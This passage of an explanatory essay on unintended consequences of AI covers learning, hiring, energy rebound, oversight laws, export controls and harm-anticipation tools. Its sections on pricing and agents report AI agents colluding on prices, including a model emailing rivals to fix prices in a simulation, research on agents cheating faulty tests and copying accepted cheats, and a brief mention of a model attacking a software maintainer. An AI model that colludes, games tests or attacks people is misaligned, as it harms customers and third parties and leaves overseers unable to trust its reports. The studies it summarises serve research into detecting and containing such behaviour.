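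What students ask AI for also seems to matter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in randomised experiments that people who had received AI help gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work alone. But participants who had asked for hints did better afterwards than those who had asked for answers. Contractor and Reyes saw a similar pattern. Students who had AI write their essays received much higher marks for them, but had no advantage in the essay they wrote alone a week later. That group had fewer than ten students, all of whom had chosen to work that way, so this is weak evidence by itself.

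The largest trial is also the most encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 55 classes with about 7,200 students. Teachers designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that ask questions before explaining and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers chose at random which classes got the tools at once and which got them a term later. The tools raised scores in exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.59, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish experiment.

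Knowledge at Wharton describes a chess course in which students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less and were still behind weeks later. They told interviewers they had known that overusing the AI would hurt their learning, but they still asked it for help in difficult positions. This resembles Merton's immediate interest, except that the students anticipated the result. For them it was a permitted outcome, even if it surprised their teachers.

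### Skills that outlast the help

Working with AI can also make people better at a job in ways that nobody planned. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that introduced software to suggest replies. The workers solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and newer staff gained the most. When the software broke down, workers who had been using it were still faster than before they got it. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. The company's staged rollout wasn't random, but the breakdowns are a good test of learning because the workers didn't choose when they happened.

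In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, and players tried more moves that no one had made before. Like the Polish study, this is a before-and-after comparison, though it covers a much longer period. A Go program also graded the moves, so a player who memorised a program's openings would appear to have improved.

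Results for other kinds of work are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite one study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. In another, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools did substantially worse on a test taken without it. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the assistant's suggestions, but two studies of such different work can't establish this.

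### When everyone writes a good letter

A careful application letter helps an employer choose partly because it takes effort to write. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are well suited to a job. All 20 write careful letters, and so do 10 of the other 80, so two out of three careful letters come from suitable people. If AI lets all 100 write careful letters, only one in five comes from a suitable person. That is the same share as among all applicants, so a careful letter no longer helps the employer choose.

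Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye (2025) studied a freelancing website that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Applicants with access wrote letters that matched the job descriptions more closely, and employers replied to them more often. But after the tool arrived, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job description and whether the employer replied fell by 51 per cent. Employers began to give more weight to applicants' work histories, which presumably made it harder for newcomers to get a first job. The website didn't assign access at random, so part of the gain in replies may reflect other differences between applicants who had the tool and those who didn't.

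Using data from the platform Freelancer.com, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) found that employers had been willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications, but stopped doing so once language models were widely available. They then built a model of this market and simulated hiring if application letters gave no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

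Some writing help makes applications more informative. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton randomly gave some of them software that corrected the writing in their résumés. Employers hired these jobseekers 8 per cent more often and were no less satisfied with them afterwards. The researchers think that clearer writing helped employers recognise ability the applicants already had. The software corrected what applicants had written, whereas a language model can write a whole letter for someone who has barely read the job description.

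The 8 per cent gain might also shrink if every applicant had the software, since some of it may have come at the expense of competitors who didn't. Boudon's students faced the same problem when they all stayed in education for two more years.

### Cheaper AI and the demand for electricity

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has been falling about 13-fold a year. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres worldwide would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025, and attributed about three-quarters of the increase to AI.

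Together, these figures resemble Jevons's story about coal, and people in the industry have made the same comparison. In January 2025 a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made investors fear that demand for computing would fall. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded online that the "Jevons paradox" had struck again. A company that sells computing intends the extra use and at most permits the extra electricity consumption that comes with it.

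A falling price per task and a rise in AI's total electricity use do not prove that one caused the other. Suppose the electricity needed for a task falls 13-fold in a year, the price falls with it, and AI's total electricity use still rises by 30 per cent. People must then be running about 17 times as many tasks. If the lower price caused all of this growth, the price elasticity of demand is about 1.1, and greater efficiency has backfired by raising total electricity use.

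If the number of tasks would have grown fivefold even at the old price, because the models had improved and more people had learned to use them, then the lower price explains only a further 3.4-fold increase. In that case the elasticity is about 0.5, and total electricity use is about a quarter of what it would have been without the efficiency gain. The observed totals are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

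The published figures are even harder to interpret than this example. Epoch AI measured cost, which also falls when companies accept lower profits, so electricity per task has probably fallen more slowly than cost. It also held the test score fixed, but the tasks customers do change over time. Someone who used to ask a chatbot a question may now have an agent work for several hours, which takes far more computing. The figure for 2030 is a projection, and shortages of chips and grid connections may hold growth back.

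To measure the rebound, researchers would need to compare customers who paid different prices for reasons unrelated to how much they wanted to use AI. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that lower costs have led to more use, which has offset an unknown part of the saving.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Many online shops and petrol stations use software that tries different prices and keeps those that earn more. Competing shops' programs may therefore learn from each other's prices.

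Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) put simple learning programs into a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They still settled on prices that earned, on average, 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make.

Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high when rivals respond to price cuts. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 14 that day. If the rival never responds, undercutting is profitable. If the rival responds by charging the low price for the next two days, the first shop gains 4 once and then loses 4 on each of those days. A program that has tried this often enough will keep its price high. Calvano and colleagues tested for this pattern by forcing one program to cut its price. The other program responded by cutting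 its own, and both prices then gradually rose again.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, always against the same opponent in an unchanging market. No real shop could give a program that much practice, so for a while it was reasonable to treat the result as a curiosity.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins did not rise if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did, according to the study's 2020 version. The increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs had to learn. The main weakness is that there is no record of which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as how quickly it responded to a competitor.

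Language models need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small, innocent-looking changes to their instructions moved those prices up or down. A shopkeeper could therefore make a market more or less competitive by the way they word an instruction.

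More recent models have also colluded openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had emailed its competitors in a simulated vending-machine business and persuaded them to fix prices. It had been told to do whatever it took to make money, and it may have recognised that the business wasn't real. Such messages between human managers would be evidence of a crime. Calvano's programs exchanged no messages, and collusion of that kind is much harder for a regulator to prove.

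*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes such collusion among agents that trade electricity, though only as a scenario. In all these cases, the firm that installs the software wants more profit and gets it. The high prices harm customers, and are unintended only in the sense that no one decided to collude.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether one agent's cheating affects the others. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents each received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

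Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the single agents shown that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't see it.

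Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent cheated as well, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. The share who copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the cheat was labelled as accepted but later overturned by an audit.

Approval matters, but it can't fully explain why agents copy a cheat, since most still did so after the audit. Agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test they can't pass honestly. Even seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent, perhaps because it suggested that honest work wouldn't succeed.

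In another experiment, Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. After three more rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, compared with 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. Like the households in Schelling's model, each agent responded only to its neighbours, but cheating spread through much of the network.

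The cheating didn't always continue. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

These experiments establish cause better than most of the studies in this section, because Vaid could change one line of a record and leave everything else the same. They are a weaker guide to ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem that couldn't be solved honestly, and about 80 per cent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported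 the faulty test every time.

Good conduct can spread through the same channels, as Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. Timing mattered in smaller teams, where 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

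Catching cheating submissions did not stop cheating from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer check each submission, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could read it, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat.

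## Do measures meant to make AI safer backfire?

Vaid's AI reviewer did too little to stop the cheating. Critics of AI regulation often make a stronger claim, that safety measures increase the danger they are meant to reduce. This is Hirschman's perversity argument applied to AI. Supporting it requires the same evidence as a claim about seat belts: what the measure was for, what happened, and what would have happened without it.

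### People who supervise algorithms

Many governments let officials use an algorithm for serious decisions only if a person reviews its output. Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Legislators are still writing similar rules for private companies. A California law will require a "human in the loop" from July 2027 when employers use software to discipline or dismiss people, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*.

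Green argues, first, that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They accept wrong recommendations and overrule right ones. They are also short of time, he points out in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. When they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on hardly helped, even when those parts had nothing to do with the disease.

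That experiment compares people with and without a bad algorithm. To judge an oversight rule, we need to compare an algorithm with and without a human reviewer. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was more accurate. As AI improves, an oversight rule could therefore make decisions less accurate, which would be a reversal if accuracy were the only aim. But these rules also exist so that somebody can hear an appeal and answer for the decision, which the experiments didn't measure.

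Green also argues that promising human review makes faulty systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a computer-generated score that rated him as likely to reoffend. The company that made the software kept its formula secret. The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had been free to disregard the score. Green calls this a perverse effect, because a safeguard against algorithms helps agencies adopt them.

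Requiring human review backfires only if the agency would otherwise have rejected the system or fixed it. Without the argument about the judge's discretion, the Wisconsin court might have banned the score or found another reason to allow it. Settling this would require comparing governments that adopted oversight rules with similar ones that did not. For now, there is fairly good evidence that human review often has little effect, but only a plausible mechanism and some examples to suggest that requiring it does harm overall.

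Human review can also work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of possible child abuse, and staff decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a fault made the software display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) recalculated them and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff had information from the caller that the software did not use. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to produce evidence that its reviewers are less likely to follow wrong scores.

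### New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The law does not forbid biased software. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and those employers to then buy fairer tools.

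The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If the software selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

Few employers have published an audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications.

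The rest are not necessarily breaking the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers judge for themselves whether they use software in any of these ways. Of two employers using the same program, only one may have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers who answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

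The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told another research team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish, because the highest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year, while a discrimination case that used the audit as evidence could cost far more. Gerchick and colleagues add that many published audits lack data on the race or sex of some applicants, which could hide ratios below 0.8.

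The law could backfire by making hiring software look fairer than it is. There is some precedent for harmful disclosures, since Andreas Leibbrandt and John List reported in 2018 that equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements discouraged applicants from racial minorities. But New York's audits are so rare and so hard to find that few applicants could have read one, which limits both the harm and the benefit.

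One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere. This may not have helped applicants there, because the people who took over the work could be more biased than the software, and no law requires an audit of them.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the right department. This may help explain why the city received very few complaints, as National Law Review's *States Take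 Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports.

The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help the city build cases, and advises companies to list their hiring software. Stricter enforcement may make the law more effective. The law produced few audits in its first two years, and we can't tell whether discrimination rose or fell, because nobody knows how much hiring software discriminated before the law or does now.

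### An audit that worked

A different kind of audit achieved its purpose. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. They named the companies when they published the results. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and reported the new results in 2019.

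| Company | Errors for dark-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

All such software might have improved over this period, so Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's made errors with 31.4 per cent of the dark-skinned women, and Kairos's with 22.5 per cent. This suggests that the audit caused much of the improvement, although we don't know how those two companies would have done in the first test. The three companies in the first audit may also have tuned their software to these photographs, in which case it improved less for other people.

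In New York, employers decide whether the law covers them, hire their own auditors and can withhold a bad result. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, chose which companies to test, didn't need their permission, and published all the results.

### Chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. Some people in AI also see these export controls as a safety measure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in early 2025 that America should use them to keep a two-year lead over China and spend part of that time on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*.

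Critics say the export controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for the model behind its success in January 2025 had cost less than 6 million dollars. The run used the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules by slowing the connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to get round the slow connections, so the controls probably did cause some of their ingenuity. But Amodei replies in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that the cost of a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was following the same trend. He is not neutral, since he campaigns for the controls and competes with DeepSeek, but Epoch AI's more recent estimate of a 13-fold annual fall also suggests that costs drop quickly without export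 controls.

Greater efficiency would not by itself show that the controls had backfired. Suppose they leave a Chinese laboratory with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and the shortage makes its engineers twice as efficient. The laboratory can then do half as much as it could have without the controls. The controls would have backfired only if they had made it more than four times as efficient. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too.

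Smuggling likewise weakens the controls but can't reverse their effect, because without the controls the same buyers could have bought the chips openly. The offset may be large. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

There is also direct evidence that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Nobody can observe how far Chinese laboratories would have got with all the chips they wanted. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is much less than the two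 years he had hoped for, but the lead might have been smaller still without the controls. The policy also changed in December 2025, when the American government announced that it would let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

The evidence is therefore consistent with a partial offset of the controls' effect, though its size is unknown. The controls could still backfire later if they lead China to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have built. But the Chinese government set up a large national fund for chipmakers in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it already wanted such an industry.

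The export controls may also have made it harder to cooperate on safety. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down and eventually coordinate with China. Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back with technological barriers. That complaint is easier to believe after four years of export controls. But China might have refused anyway, and President Trump, who had no such grievance, also rejected the idea.

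### Did warnings speed up the race?

A warning can prevent what it predicts if people act on it, but some people have responded to warnings about AI by building AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, gives an example in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that people might lose control of very capable AI. The book alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build such AI himself.

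Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman and others. Earlier that year, Altman had written to him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2021, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, largely because of concerns about safety. In 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had done more to accelerate it than anyone else, by helping DeepMind get funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was writing about a critic, which may have affected what he said, but he was in a position to know why he had started the company.

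Safety research had a similar effect. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They hoped it would help make AI do what people want. The method later helped turn language models into useful chatbots, and the success of ChatGPT in 2022 drew enormous investment into the field.

The usual reply is that others would have built the technology anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, in 2017, and Google had its own chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, so somebody would very probably have built these systems. But Google did not offer its chatbot to the general public until OpenAI's success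 pressured it to, so it is much less clear that AI would have come as soon.

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and the race began. This shows how little one company can achieve by waiting. It also shows that a company can be right to expect its competitors to continue and help cause them to do so, since OpenAI's own founders had reasoned that somebody would build AI in any case. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies made a similar point in an open letter, writing that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

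Amodei also argues that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, in a "race to the top". There is some evidence for this. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to build faster as well as more safely, and that its own standard of safety is far too low. He also points out that a company could set an example without being in the lead.

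The record shows that fear of AI helped to create at least two of the leading laboratories, but not how much this sped up AI's development, or whether AI would have been safer if other people had built it more slowly. Most of the warnings were meant to make AI safer, so evidence that it arrived sooner would not be enough to show that they backfired.

### A six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would shift the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.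 The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Both could be right. The delay applies only to pretraining, the first stage of training, and Anthropic's other research continues. Six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead over its rivals and still make almost no difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The estimate is that the delay has a small effect, not that it backfires. It also does not measure whether the delay achieves its stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its models against theft, the delay will do some good even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. The delay could backfire if a less careful company took the lead in the meantime, but it is too early to tell.

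Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop better ones. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project expects such waits to have more effect than the delay in pretraining, if companies keep to them with each new model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
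|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model of events that haven't happened, and Lifland stresses that the range of possible results is wide.

Even the six weeks are hard for outsiders to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. However, the company had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus could have exposed it to legal action.

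## Can the consequences of AI systems be anticipated?

A developer can use a delay like Anthropic's to test a model, but some effects appear only after many people have come to rely on it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote the rest of his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

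One of Collingridge's examples was the car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to the air and to cities, they had built suburbs where it was hard to live without a car.

Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Two years before the Polish centres installed their software, Europe's endoscopy society warned that doctors might lose skill. And OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, although hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. But even though software is easy to change late, people don't easily give up the habits they have formed around it. Students who do their homework with AI, for example, won't stop because a company updates a model.

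Better methods could reduce some of Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences more than others. Developers can learn a missing fact if somebody already knows it, and a good set of questions can stop them from looking at only part of a situation. But a manager who badly wants to release a product can skip the questions or ignore the answers.

### What researchers do

Do and colleagues asked 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom had released a product to the public, whether they tried to anticipate the effects of their work on society. They generally thought this was important but rarely did it. They had no established method for doing so, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly. Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, add that none of the 20 routinely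 used existing toolkits.

Lacking a method for anticipating consequences is a form of ignorance, and the pressure to publish is an example of what Merton called immediacy of interest. A better toolkit would help only with the lack of a method, and as Merton noted, foresight takes time from other work.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried to change the incentive by requiring every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad, though the organisers wrote that they would not reject a paper solely because of this statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10 per cent of papers in effect declined to give one, usually by stating that the requirement did not apply. Words like "positive" were more common than words like "negative",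 but this is a crude measure, because a sentence denying any negative effects also contains the word "negative".

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 such statements. About 24 per cent discussed bias and 19 per cent privacy, but only 6 per cent discussed work and jobs. Many were vague. For example, one team described the benefits of its method and added that, like any method of its kind, it might have military uses, which is true but too general to help anyone prevent a particular harm.

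The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It listed fraudulent academic essays as a possible misuse more than two years before ChatGPT made them a widespread problem in schools. A careful statement can therefore anticipate a real consequence, but this one did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT or do much to help schools prepare for it.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in which authors report whether they have discussed negative effects. According to the instructions, which appear in papers such as *FormCoach* (2025), the conference rejects papers without a checklist, but answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "no" and explains that it mentions a benefit but no harms. That may be reasonable for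 a paper on statistics, but the checklist would also allow the same answer for a paper on face recognition.

Reviewers can also refer a paper to ethics specialists. NeurIPS (2026) describes their role as advisory and rejection on ethical grounds as rare.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what authors do after such a warning. They used records from another conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews and rejected papers. They found 446 papers that a reviewer had flagged on ethical grounds and that appeared elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they mainly changed the wording. In the other 76 (17 per cent) they changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing details that could identify people in their data.

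This figure leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of the warning, but some of the 76 might have made the change anyway. In 6 of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, the warning was unnecessary because the authors were already following the practice in question. The timing is also a weakness, because authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time reviewers see their paper. Collingridge's dilemma therefore arises even within a single research project. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before data collection and experiments begin.

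### Tools for imagining harms

The simplest tools are structured prompts, which direct people's attention to things they might overlook. One deck of cards prompts designers to consider what would happen if people used their system in other countries. In an exercise called the Futures Wheel, a team writes a change in the middle of a page, surrounds it with its likely effects, and then adds the effects of those effects. Governments and companies also use long questionnaires called impact assessments. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) noted that hardly anyone had tested whether the assessments worked.

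Another approach is to give developers a catalogue of harms that have already occurred elsewhere. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built one, *BLIP*, from technology journalism. In one study, nine researchers listed every undesirable consequence in their field that they knew of or could find online, then used the catalogue to add an average of seven more each. In a second study, six researchers each found several consequences that applied to their own projects, taking less than 15 minutes on average.

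A catalogue of incidents can't include a harm that hasn't happened yet. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared security experts' ranking of threats to language models with a large collection of reported incidents. Two new threats that the experts considered serious had almost no reported incidents. The experts may be wrong about them, but a developer who relied only on the incidents would have overlooked them.

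Language models can suggest harms that are in no catalogue. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool that shows developers news about similar failures and uses a language model to suggest who might use an application and whom it might harm. In their study, 42 people listed the possible harms of an email summariser, practised on another program with one of three tools, and then listed the possible harms of an article summariser without help. People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than before, and those who had used a simpler version of it listed 3 more. Those who had used a written guide listed slightly fewer than before.

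Seven specialists rated how likely and how severe the harms were, and the average ratings did not change. But the specialists barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So the tool clearly helps people think of more harms, but we can't tell whether it helps them think of the right ones. The low agreement also suggests that judging harms is harder than listing them.

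These tools may also help least with the systems that take the most expertise to assess. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people. AI suggestions improved teams' assessments of a chatbot companion, but not of software that decides who receives a donated kidney.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a test based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted its cars with software to cheat emissions tests. The researchers removed the names and asked a language model about the scheme. Its first answer missed the risks. After a simulation of the consequences, its answer warned of legal trouble and damage to the company's reputation, but not of the harm the exhaust did to other people. The test covers only one case, which the researchers chose knowing how it ended, and the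 scandal was probably in the model's training data.

None of these studies checked the lists against what later happened. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) could have done so with its data on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. Its system finds past incidents that resemble a new product, and it beat a simpler method in 86 per cent of comparisons, but a language model judged these by choosing the recommendations that looked more useful. A better test would be to have teams record their predictions before a release and compare them a year later with the harms that occurred. Counting false alarms as well as misses would remove the automatic advantage of long lists.

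### Asking, testing and watching

Developers can also ask the people a system will affect, who often know things that the developers don't. Many Black patients could have told the maker of the hospital software in Obermeyer's study why their care cost so little. Anna Brown and colleagues (2019) held workshops on child welfare software with 83 people, including families that had been through the system. Much of the families' discomfort with the software came from distrust of the agency, which a test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed. The workshops did not check which of the participants' concerns came true. Consultation also requires knowing whom to ask. Nobody could have consulted the maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked, because nobody knew that the model would choose that project.

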